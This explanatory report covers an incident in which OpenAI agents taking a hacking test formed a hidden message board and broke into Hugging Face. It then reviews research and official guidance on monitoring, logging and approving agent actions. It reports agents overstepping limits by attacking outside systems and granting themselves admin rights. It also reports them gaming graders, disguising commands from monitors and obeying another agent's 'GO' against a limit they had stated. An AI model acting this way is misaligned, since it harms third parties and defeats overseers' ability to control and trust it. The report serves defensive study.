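Investigators of the July breach had more evidence about the agents involved than most companies will ever have about their own, so the case is a good test of how well anyone can explain an agent's actions. OpenAI could search records of both the attack and the model's training, and outside investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. This evidence shows fairly clearly what the agents were trying to achieve, but much less clearly why they so often went past limits they had recognised.

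### What OpenAI found in the model's training

OpenAI names four causes: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

These models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the grader can't detect cheating, training can make cheating more likely too. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it could send test inputs to a hidden copy and look at the outputs. The agent found a flaw in this setup, reached the original and handed in a copy, which earned a high reward. In its chain of thought, it had asked whether this was allowed,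 then wrote "We just need solve" and continued.

OpenAI's technical report describes another task, in which a post on a practice social media site had to show a particular time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. The right response was probably to say that the task couldn't be done as given, but training rewarded the agent for getting around the obstacle.

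OpenAI searched the training runs with monitors that read the chain of thought. During one run that contributed to the main model behind the breach, agents probed the systems around them more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of legitimate training in which agents shared work through an official tool. Typically, one agent left a note for itself in a shared system, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present.

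These trends fit OpenAI's explanation but don't prove it, and OpenAI writes only that the rewards "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. Testing the explanation properly would require retraining the model without the faulty tasks to see whether it still attacked, which would be very expensive. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this part depends on OpenAI's own analysis. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine such questions, including whether a developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

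The evidence on persistence is more specific. Before the breach, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

However, an agent with a hard task also works for longer, and the technical report shows that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. An agent that solves its task in 20 minutes has little time to find a message board. Readers can't use the 93% figure to separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of the time spent on it.

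The number of impossible tasks is also unclear. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30–40%, well above the 22% that no model had solved. The difference may arise because OpenAI's grader checked whether an agent had the right answer but not how the agent got it, so models could have "solved" some impossible tasks by cheating.

### What the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face

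To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent had to submit a flag, a secret string it was supposed to get by exploiting a particular weakness. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Submitting it would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI had never switched on the check of how an agent got the flag. But the agents' instructions warned that other approaches would fail, and the published paper on the test described such a check. The agents concluded that a grader would read their transcripts. Some kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer, hoping to get past the check.

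METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents and label the motives each one expressed, with more than one label allowed per agent. All 100 had joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most new agents joined.

| Motive expressed in the agent's reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
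| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled about 60 of the agents as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or records of other attempts. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully and considers these two motives hard to separate. For example, an agent might read another agent's transcript to copy its solution or to see how the scorer had treated it.

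OpenAI's technical report describes the attack mostly as an attempt to steal solutions. Its blog post of the same day gives slightly more weight to the agents' theories about the scorer, which makes it closer to METR's account. In all three accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass their test.

The wish to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that others would learn something. METR describes one with a very large remaining budget that worried about forfeiting its chance, but agreed after other agents urged it on. Many of the volunteers thought they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Other agents took on work that someone on the board had assigned. OpenAI describes this as adopting another agent's goals, and quotes one agent that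 noticed it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" from its original task.

### The agent that waited for "GO"

One agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. In its chain of thought, it wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and that its instructions covered the test's target, not Hugging Face. It paused, but went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another into behaviour nobody intended.

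The reasoning text shows that the agent did not misunderstand its instructions. The agent stated the limit correctly before crossing it, so a clearer statement of the same rule would probably not have helped.

The text doesn't show why the agent went ahead after receiving "GO". Training in teamwork may have taught the model to treat a message from another agent as an instruction, or the deadline may have cut its deliberation short. The agent might also have gone ahead without any message. The reason matters because teaching agents to distrust instructions from other agents would help in the first case but not in the last.

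METR describes an agent that had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent to do so. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean deceiving a person, and the first agent seems to have obeyed. The board could therefore restrain agents as well as encourage them, which suggests that they treated it as an authority. But another agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for carrying on, and at least one decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. AI models picked most of these examples from more than a thousand transcripts, so the examples don't show which kind of reasoning was typical.

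An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could return the agent to the moment before "GO" and run it 100 times with the message and 100 times without. If it proceeded 80 times with the message and ten times without, the message clearly mattered. They could then repeat the test with a different deadline or sender. But METR had no access to the main model, and OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Cutting off access to a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, but it prevents the most informative experiments.

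### Asking an agent to explain itself

Asking the agent afterwards, as PocketOS's founder did, is the easiest way to get an explanation, but an outsider with the same record of the run could write an equally convincing one. To test such explanations, researchers need cases where they know from other evidence why the agent acted as it did.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an inaccurate account of how it had done simple arithmetic. The model correctly added 36 and 59, and when the researchers asked how, it described the method children learn at school, including carrying the one. Measurements of its internal activity showed that one process had estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

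In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether a model could report a change he had made to its internal activity. He found the pattern of activity that accompanies a particular concept, added that pattern while the model was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. So a model's account of itself can reflect what is happening inside it, but not reliably.

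Models can be better at reporting what they did than why they did it. Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, trained a version of GPT-5 to add a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. The report was rewarded only for honesty, so admitting to cheating did not reduce the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. A company could learn from such a report that its agent had used someone else's password, but the report would be much weaker evidence of why the agent did so.

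### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation written afterwards, because the model's later steps build on that text. But the chain of thought can still omit something that influenced the model.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested for such omissions in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, presumably because of the hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers also trained models in settings with a built-in way to cheat. The models learned to cheat more than 99% of the time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned it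 less than 2% of the time.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used GPT-4o to monitor a coding agent for cheating. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 60% when it saw the actions alone. When the researchers then penalised the agent in training for thoughts that revealed cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor became much less useful.

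The two studies may have reached different results because they used different tasks. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. To cheat at a long programming task, it usually has to plan several steps and keep track of the results. The Hugging Face attack was much more like the programming task, since agents spent days looking for weaknesses and coordinating with one another.

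The July agents wrote openly about their plans. Many discussed how to deceive the scorer, but METR searched the transcripts for agents disguising their own reasoning and found no evidence of it. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their thoughts, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

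The agents' reasoning was occasionally more accurate than the record of their actions. When agents disguised their commands, they could have fooled a monitor that saw only the tool calls, but in their reasoning they described the deception and celebrated when it worked.

But METR needed AI to read most of this text. GPT-5.6 Sol searched about 1,300 transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour. An early search for deception missed all the falsified commands. A later search for tampering found 96 transcripts with falsified commands but missed the agent that had founded the message board, even though that agent had also falsified some.

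GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR saw no sign that it had lied to the investigators, but couldn't rule that out.

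Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) treats investigator Ryan Greenblatt's complaint about such errors as a reason to doubt OpenAI's plan to rely on AI monitors. The complaint is a reason for caution, but a monitor needs to notice that a run has gone wrong, which is easier than METR's task of reconstructing who did what and why.

One investigator was more positive in a post archived by The Code, calling the team's overall understanding of the agents' reasoning "pretty good" on some important questions, including whether the agents knew their behaviour was unwanted. The investigator also predicted that such investigations will become harder. In September 2026 OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, was harder to monitor.

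### Measuring what happens inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, calculates with them and turns the result back into text. Interpretability researchers record these numbers and try to work out what they represent. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a simpler network to stand in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This network separated the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a place. The researchers could then trace how one feature influenced another as the model produced an answer.

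The researchers tested these explanations by changing a feature and checking whether the answer changed as expected. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence of a cause than anything the model writes about itself, because the researchers altered the supposed cause and observed the effect.

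The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short. Most of the July transcripts were long, often many millions of tokens. A researcher would have to choose a few moments to examine, and the pause before "GO" would be a good candidate. But the researcher would also need access to the model, which OpenAI had blocked.

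Probes are a simpler way to use the same numbers. A probe is a statistical detector that learns from labelled examples to recognise a pattern of internal activity. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers in the researchers' tests. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defence.

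A probe detects a pattern that tends to accompany deception, so it can raise an alarm but can't show what led to the deception. It might also miss kinds of deception that its training examples didn't cover. Most companies couldn't use a probe on their agents, because they rent the model from a developer that doesn't give them access to the model's internal activity. The model in this study, like those in the experiments on self-reports and hints, dates from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may give quite different results.

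### Would OpenAI's current monitors have caught the agents?

According to the technical report, OpenAI's current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The page would have come by early on 10 July, when the agents' new message board was less than two days old.

The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight. For its review of old transcripts, it deliberately made its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour in this incident, and the monitors now in use presumably benefited from that work. A monitor trained to detect secret message boards should detect this one, but the test doesn't show whether it would detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

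Even a poor monitor might have passed, because there were so many agents to detect. If it detected only 5% of the agents on the message board, it would still have had a 92% chance of detecting at least one of the first 50, assuming that its misses were independent. But the agents ran on the same models and did similar things, so a monitor that missed one would be more likely to miss the others. At a company with a single agent, the same monitor would have only a 5% chance of detecting it.

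OpenAI also tried its automated review of tool calls, which it already recommended to customers, on transcripts from the attack. In these preliminary experiments, the review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript tested. This result is somewhat more convincing because OpenAI did not design the feature around this incident. However, it doesn't show how often the review would interrupt customers' agents, which normally do much less suspicious work than a hacking test.

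A fairer test would be to freeze a monitor, then try it on incidents that weren't used to design it and on many harmless runs. The escape on 20 September was a real test of this kind, and OpenAI's monitors reportedly passed it, but one success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. In July, paging staff sooner would not have guaranteed that the agents were stopped sooner, given how staff handled the alerts they did get.

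### When a security team needs an explanation and when a prediction is enough

Explaining an agent's action requires identifying what would have had to be different for the agent not to take it, whereas predicting further trouble requires only a sign that usually comes before it.

The link between unsolved tasks and the message board is already useful for prediction. A security team could watch agents more closely after they have failed at a task several times, even without knowing whether the difficulty of the task or the length of the run causes the problem. To prevent the problem, the team would need to know which it is. If impossible tasks are the cause, the team should remove them or let agents report that a task can't be done. If the cause is the length of the run, a time limit would probably help more.

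A security team can pause an agent based on a prediction of what it will do, without knowing its motive. If an agent that answers customers' emails starts searching for passwords, the team should stop it before anyone works out why. Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* argues that security teams need to detect an agent's intent, and recommends finding ways to recognise when an agent departs from its authorised objective. This is good advice, but "intent" makes the task sound harder than it is, because a team can recognise a departure by comparing the agent's actions with its assignment.

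Deciding to restart is different, because the team has to judge whether a repair has removed the cause. When OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, it had fixed the weakness the agents had used, but the agents still had impossible tasks and the same reasons to look for a way out. They soon found one. If a team can't explain what an agent did, it should assume the agent will try again and ask whether the remaining barriers would stop it.

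Decisions about access depend less on knowing why the agents acted as they did. An agent with no route to Hugging Face couldn't have attacked it, whether the agent was obeying other agents, responding to a deadline or acting on a decision it had already made. Security teams should therefore base an agent's permissions on the most harm it could do with them rather than on a theory of how it thinks.

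An uncertain explanation can still be worth acting on if the remedy is easy to test. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a person about the misconduct, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Those may not have been the real reasons. But OpenAI could give half the agents in its next test a simple way to report a problem or an impossible task, then check whether they use it and whether fewer of them than in the other half start looking for a way out.

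## Official advice on running agents, and what companies can trace and stop

Official advice from 2026 focuses on what an organisation should decide before an agent starts work, such as which tasks it may do, who is responsible for it and how to shut it down. Surveys suggest that most companies haven't settled these questions, but the firms behind those surveys sell agent security.

### What the agencies recommend

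The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and partner agencies in four other countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to ask first whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. Organisations should give an agent little access at first, add more in stages, and be ready to withdraw access after a failure.

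The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which co-wrote the guidance, summarised it for British organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC told them to work out in advance who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. It added that an agent is not ready to deploy if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Taken literally, the requirement to understand an agent's actions would rule out almost every agent. Even the investigators of the Hugging Face breach couldn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Monitoring and containment are more realistic conditions.

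On 20 August, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had sanctioned, the NCSC published interim advice for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. As reported by Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it tells them to:

- write down what the agent may do, what it must never do and when it has to ask a person
- always run the agent in a sandbox, with network access denied by default where possible
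- give each agent its own identity, and only the permissions and credentials its task needs
- for higher-risk uses, name the people responsible for the agent and have someone watch it in real time
- keep protected logs of the agent's work and of the systems around it
- be able to halt the agent immediately, which may mean cutting off its network access and its connection to the model as well as ending its process.

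The two documents differ on how much risk is acceptable. The May guidance restricts agents to low-risk work. The August advice allows for some organisations letting agents make decisions on live systems with little human involvement, and recommends that they decide how much risk they will tolerate and choose controls to match. The August advice is more useful to a company that already runs such agents, but a company could set a high tolerance and still claim to have followed it.

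The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, then extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have been shown to work. OpenAI's weekend alerts in June and July show why it helps to start with office hours.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that formal guidance would eventually replace the NCSC's August advice. It is not clear whether that guidance has appeared. Two later pieces of NCSC advice are not the promised replacement. The September advice, described in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, helps security teams choose low-risk defensive tasks to automate. The advice of 24 November, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, concerns attacks by other people's agents.

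### Which actions a person should approve

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve actions where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as resetting a system, deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions these are, because an agent that chose for itself could classify its own mistake as routine.

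People could not approve everything that agents do. Anthropic's automated screen made a billion decisions in August, and at five seconds each, those would have kept more than 8,000 people busy full time all month.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still includes human oversight as one of ten principles for managing agents. Bengio and colleagues warn that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. People who rely on an automated checker therefore need to test it, for example by giving it dangerous actions that it should block. Few companies could do this as thoroughly as the developers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no organisation can make agents reliable and secure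 on its own.

As a compromise, the joint guidance proposes requiring several agents to agree before an action of moderate risk, and a person to approve as well if the stakes are high. This saves human attention for the decisions that need it most. But agents that run on the same model may miss the same problems, so approval from three of them could add little to approval from one.

### What companies say they can trace and stop

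The most direct figures on what companies do come from Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026). ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* says the survey covered more than 380 security and technology professionals, and cites an earlier survey commissioned by Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents.

| What the agencies ask for | What respondents reported | Survey |
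|---|---|---|
| Records of what each agent did | 12.5% could consistently trace the full path of every agent, from instruction to outcome | Salt Security |
| Logs that people can use promptly | 15.7% could reconstruct an agent's previous day in minutes, and 64.5% would need hours or days | Salt Security |
| A way to halt an agent at once | 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly | Salt Security |
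| Only the access a task needs | Nearly three-quarters said agents often got more | Aembit |
| A separate identity for each agent | 68% couldn't accurately tell agents' activity from people's | Aembit |

These figures don't show how many companies have named an owner for each agent or kept agents to low-risk tasks. Salt Security's survey gives some indirect evidence about low-risk tasks. In it, 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected that an agent took an unauthorised or unexpected action in the past year. Of those, 41.9% said an agent had changed or deleted data, so at least some of these agents had access that could do damage.

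Some of the questions set a higher standard than the agencies do. The NCSC wants an organisation to be able to stop an agent immediately, which a person with a working switch could do without automation. Most respondents who lacked an automatic stop could still intervene by hand or take the whole application down. That may be good enough while someone is on duty. Similarly, a company that could trace nine of its ten agents would not be counted in the 12.5%.

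It is also unclear whether the percentages cover all respondents or only the 86% whose organisations used agents. If everyone answered the question about tracing, and those without agents all said no, the share answering yes among organisations with agents would be 14.5%.

The sponsors' interests also matter, since Salt Security (2026) advertises protection for models, agents, the connections between them and the data they use. Neither its summary nor ITPro's article explains how it found its respondents. People who agree to answer a security company's questions about agents may have had more trouble with them than most, or may know more about the gaps. A random sample of 380 people would give the 12.5% figure a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that margin doesn't apply if the sample wasn't random.

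Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly found that many organisations relied on fixed credentials and lacked policies for managing agents' identities. The Alliance is an industry body, but Strata, which sells identity management, commissioned the survey. All three sponsors sell what their research found lacking, so the agreement between their findings is not strong corroboration.

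None of these surveys tested what companies can do, either. A manager who has never tried to reconstruct what an agent did in a day can only guess how long it would take, and would probably guess too low. The surveys' general findings are still plausible, since even OpenAI, which has far more expertise in agents than most companies, was slow to stop its own in July. A company could get a better answer than any survey provides by picking an agent at random and timing how long someone takes to account for everything it did the day before.

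### Agents that nobody registered

An organisation can't trace or stop an agent it doesn't know about. The joint guidance therefore recommends a register that ties each approved agent to a role. The organisation should regularly compare the register with the agents actually running, and its systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't listed.

In Salt Security's survey, 32.9% of respondents had found an unauthorised, unregistered or misconfigured MCP server in the past year. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Including respondents who only suspected one brings the share to 54.3%. The question covers both unapproved connections and approved ones with the wrong settings, so the figures don't measure how common unapproved agents are.

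Unapproved agents may be hard to find because many work through an employee's account. Just over half of Aembit's respondents said that agents at least occasionally inherit access intended for people or other systems. If an employee connects an agent to the sales database with their own password, the login looks like any other by an approved user, and a rule that refuses unregistered agents never applies. The register works only if each agent must have its own identity.

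The NCSC also suggests making agents recognisable to outsiders by using internet addresses that anyone can trace to the operator and putting identifying information in outgoing messages. A gym or a hosting company that noticed strange activity would then know whom to call. These identifiers would help less with an agent that had escaped its sandbox, because it might be using a route that doesn't add them.

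### A log of one agent handing work to another

Suppose a furniture shop runs two agents overnight, one to answer customers' emails and one to pay refunds. In the morning, staff find a £640 refund for a dining table and open the log.

| Time | Who acted | Action | Result | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:40 | Maria, customer service manager | Told the email agent to answer tonight's emails and refund delivery fees on late orders | Run started | Grant 1: delivery fees up to £30, until 06:00 |
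| 02:14 | Email agent | Read a complaint about order 5512 | Customer wants a full refund | Grant 1 |
| 02:15 | Email agent | Asked the refund agent to refund order 5512 in full | Task 7 created | (blank) |
| 02:16 | Refund agent | Paid the customer £640 | Bank confirmed payment | Task 7 |

The log shows what happened, when, and that the refund agent was acting on task 7. It doesn't show who authorised the refund, because the field for who authorised task 7 is empty.

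If the missing entry was "Grant 1", the email agent exceeded Maria's limit and the refund agent should have refused. If it was "Grant 2: full refund for order 5512, approved by Tom at 16:50", the payment was correct. Every other entry would be the same either way. Maria's grant is the only one in the log, but the payment may not have been made under it, because Tom could have given his approval in a different system.

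The joint guidance calls for delegations that expire and for recorded grant chains, so that someone can trace each delegation back to the person who began it. The system that issues the grants should fill in the authority field. If the email agent filled it in, the agent could write "approved by Maria" after misreading her instruction or following an instruction in the customer's email.

Results should come from the system that carried out the action, in this case the bank, because a request can fail. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 coding agent sessions and found that 40 of 3,548 requested file edits, or 1.1%, never succeeded. A log that recorded only the requests would show all 40 as done.

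The agents also must not be able to alter the log. The joint guidance recommends running them without permission to write to it, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. Khan and K S built a prototype log that makes tampering easier to detect. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match from that point on. The prototype detected the one change they made to test it. But an intruder who controls the whole file could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so a company should keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else.

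Detailed logs can also expose secrets. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access tokens in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Agents had repeated secrets in their messages and put them into commands. An agent looking for a credential, as the PocketOS agent did, could find one in an unprotected log.

The prototype avoids this by leaving out messages, commands and the output of tools. But if the furniture shop's night were logged the same way, the log would omit the words "in full", and the reviewer would have to find out what the email agent had requested some other way. A better compromise for the shop would be to keep the amounts and instructions, remove anything that looks like a password, and limit who can read the rest.

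### A complete log can still be too long to use

All 45 sessions came from the first author's work computer, where he used the GitHub Copilot agent in a code editor between April and October 2026. His sessions produced 102,233 records, which would take 57 hours to read at two seconds each. The prototype reduced the sessions to a fifth of their original size, but 42,398 events remained.

Someone returning to an agent usually has only a few minutes to catch up. The developer returned 195 times to a session that had been idle for more than half an hour, and in half of those cases it had been idle for at least two and a half hours. He needed to know what had changed and whether it worked. An investigator looking into a break-in needs every record, in order, and can spend a week going through them.

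A company can serve both by storing the full log safely and generating a short list of exceptions from it. The joint guidance suggests combining human review with automated analysis, and looking first at cases where a safeguard was triggered or a person refused an action. At the furniture shop, one rule flagging refunds above £30 would have put the £640 payment at the top of the morning's list.

Such a list contains only what someone thought to look for, and an automated search can miss even that, as METR found with the Hugging Face transcripts. So a short list with nothing alarming on it doesn't prove that the night went well.

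Salt Security's figures probably combine both kinds of problem. Some of the 64.5% who would need hours or days to reconstruct what an agent did in a day may have complete logs that are slow to read, while others may have to assemble the record from several systems. Either way, the reconstruction would come too late to help anyone decide whether to stop the agent.

One agent can also pass work to another through a shared file, without sending a message. In Khan and K S's records, one session often changed a file that a later session read, with a median gap of 8.8 days. They tried to detect these hand-overs by looking for sessions that began within ten minutes of another's end, but this found only six of the 24 linked pairs. A reviewer tracing the source of a mistake therefore needs a record of which session last changed each file, and can't rely on the order in which the sessions ran.

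### When an agent says it has finished

Khan and K S mainly asked how often the agent checked its work before handing it back. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one user message to the next, and 893 of these included a change to code. They then used a set of rules to look for any check after the last change, such as running the program, opening the page in a browser or running tests.

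The rules labelled 25.1% of the episodes "unverified", meaning that they contained no check. To test the rules, the first author inspected 30 "unverified" and 30 "verified" episodes without seeing the labels, and agreed with the rules on 25 of the "unverified" episodes and 29 of the "verified" ones. Correcting for these errors gives an estimate of 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

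The figure depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the rules gave 42.1%, partly because it ignored informal methods that the agent often used. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of all checks. Much more often, the agent ran what it had just changed, which counted as a check even though a program can start without errors and still calculate the wrong discount.

The agent's own to-do list was a worse guide to what was finished. Of 322 items the agent marked complete after changing files, 186 (57.8%) were marked without a check after the change.

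An unverified change might still be fine. It might only correct a spelling, or the developer might have tested it himself. The study covers one developer and one agent, and each episode ended with a new message from the user, so someone was around to notice problems. In an overnight run, the agent might do more checks because it has time for them, or it might build six hours of work on a change it never tested.

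A company can reduce the uncertainty by having the harness record whether a check ran after the last edit and whether it passed. The programmer who arrives at work to find a message that the shop's tests now pass could then see whether the agent ran them on the final version of the code.

### Whether a recorded decision controls what happens

An audit trail might show that a person approved or refused an action, but this matters only if the decision changed what the software did. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated environments by looking for refused actions that went ahead and approved actions that were never carried out.

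Their largest experiment covered 3,300 episodes with three models, mostly involving changes to online shopping orders. The user approved the action in every episode, so the experiment tested only the second kind of failure. The agents left approved work unfinished in 68 episodes, or 2.1%. GPT-6.1-Sol accounted for 44 of these, Claude Haiku 5.5 for 18 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for six. In a smaller test of the same kind, one agent received approval for two actions, carried out the first and asked again about the second. Not every unfinished case was an error. Another agent found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm, as a careful employee might have done.

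In a separate test, the researchers ran 100 episodes with each of three models, and no agent carried out an action the user had refused. With that many episodes, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The result is encouraging for the models, but the software around them did worse.

CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had saved the approval and all the data, but didn't return to the waiting step when it resumed. After the researchers fixed this, all 672 went through. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in a single reply. In each case, the log would contain a valid approval, so someone who read only the approvals would assume the work had been done.

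Agno, a third framework, acted on outdated approvals. In a banking simulation, the user approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the money, but the transfer still went ahead in all four cases tested with each model. Agno also carried out transfers that the user had withdrawn before the agent resumed, because it processed the saved approval before reading the new message. The joint guidance warns about this weakness and recommends rechecking permission at each action.

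The researchers also tested workflows that people had published for n8n, a tool for connecting online services. In four of the 59 that they could compare, clicking "Reject" didn't prevent the action. Three of these never checked the answer, so they sent the customer a reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post anyway. The fourth followed its path for rejected requests, but that path set the request's status to "Approved", so anyone who audited it later would find a false record of consent.

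All four had an approval step, so an inspector who checked only whether the step existed would have passed them. The researchers selected workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, and chose many of their other cases because they expected trouble, so none of these rates is an estimate of how often such failures happen in real companies. A company that relies on approvals can run a simple test by rejecting a request in a test environment and checking that the order, account or website hasn't changed.

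### What the EU AI Act requires of organisations that use agents

The EU AI Act will make some of this advice compulsory, but only for high-risk uses. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months.

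Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on what it does. One that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness would generally be covered, but one that fixes bugs in a shop's website would not. Article 26 sets a minimum time for keeping logs, but doesn't require them to record who authorised each hand-over between agents.

The duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

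## When the agent itself is updated: new versions, new models and changed tools

Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code has 26 entries for October 2026, spread over 21 days. Most of the changes were small, but a few altered what an unattended run could do or how long it could last.

### The parts that change separately

An agent consists of a model, a harness, connected tools and permission settings. The table shows how each one changes in Claude Code.

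| Part | Who changes it | How the customer finds out | Can the old version stay? | What a change can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic | From the changelog | Yes, if the customer names the exact version, until Anthropic retires it | How well the agent follows instructions, and what it costs |
| Harness | Anthropic | From the changelog, though some entries give no detail | Yes, on the customer's own machines, but Anthropic can switch some features remotely | The agent's memory, time limits, the customer's own checks |
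| Connected tools | Whoever makes or runs each tool | Only if the tool's maker announces it | Only if the customer runs its own copy | Connections, and what the agent can read and do |
| Permission settings | The customer, and Anthropic through its defaults | By announcement for big changes, otherwise from the changelog | Yes, if the customer sets them explicitly, though an update can change what a rule means | Which actions go ahead, wait or fail |

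Anthropic replaced the default Sonnet model on 28 September, the default Haiku model on 7 October and the default Fable model on 9 November. In November it also moved Pro and Max users who had saved Fable 5.1 to a general "fable" setting, and anyone who wanted the old version had to switch back. Larger organisations kept the old version until they allowed the move. Since 25 September administrators have been able to block every model version they haven't listed by name. Claude Code may also switch models in the middle of a run when a safeguard flags a message.

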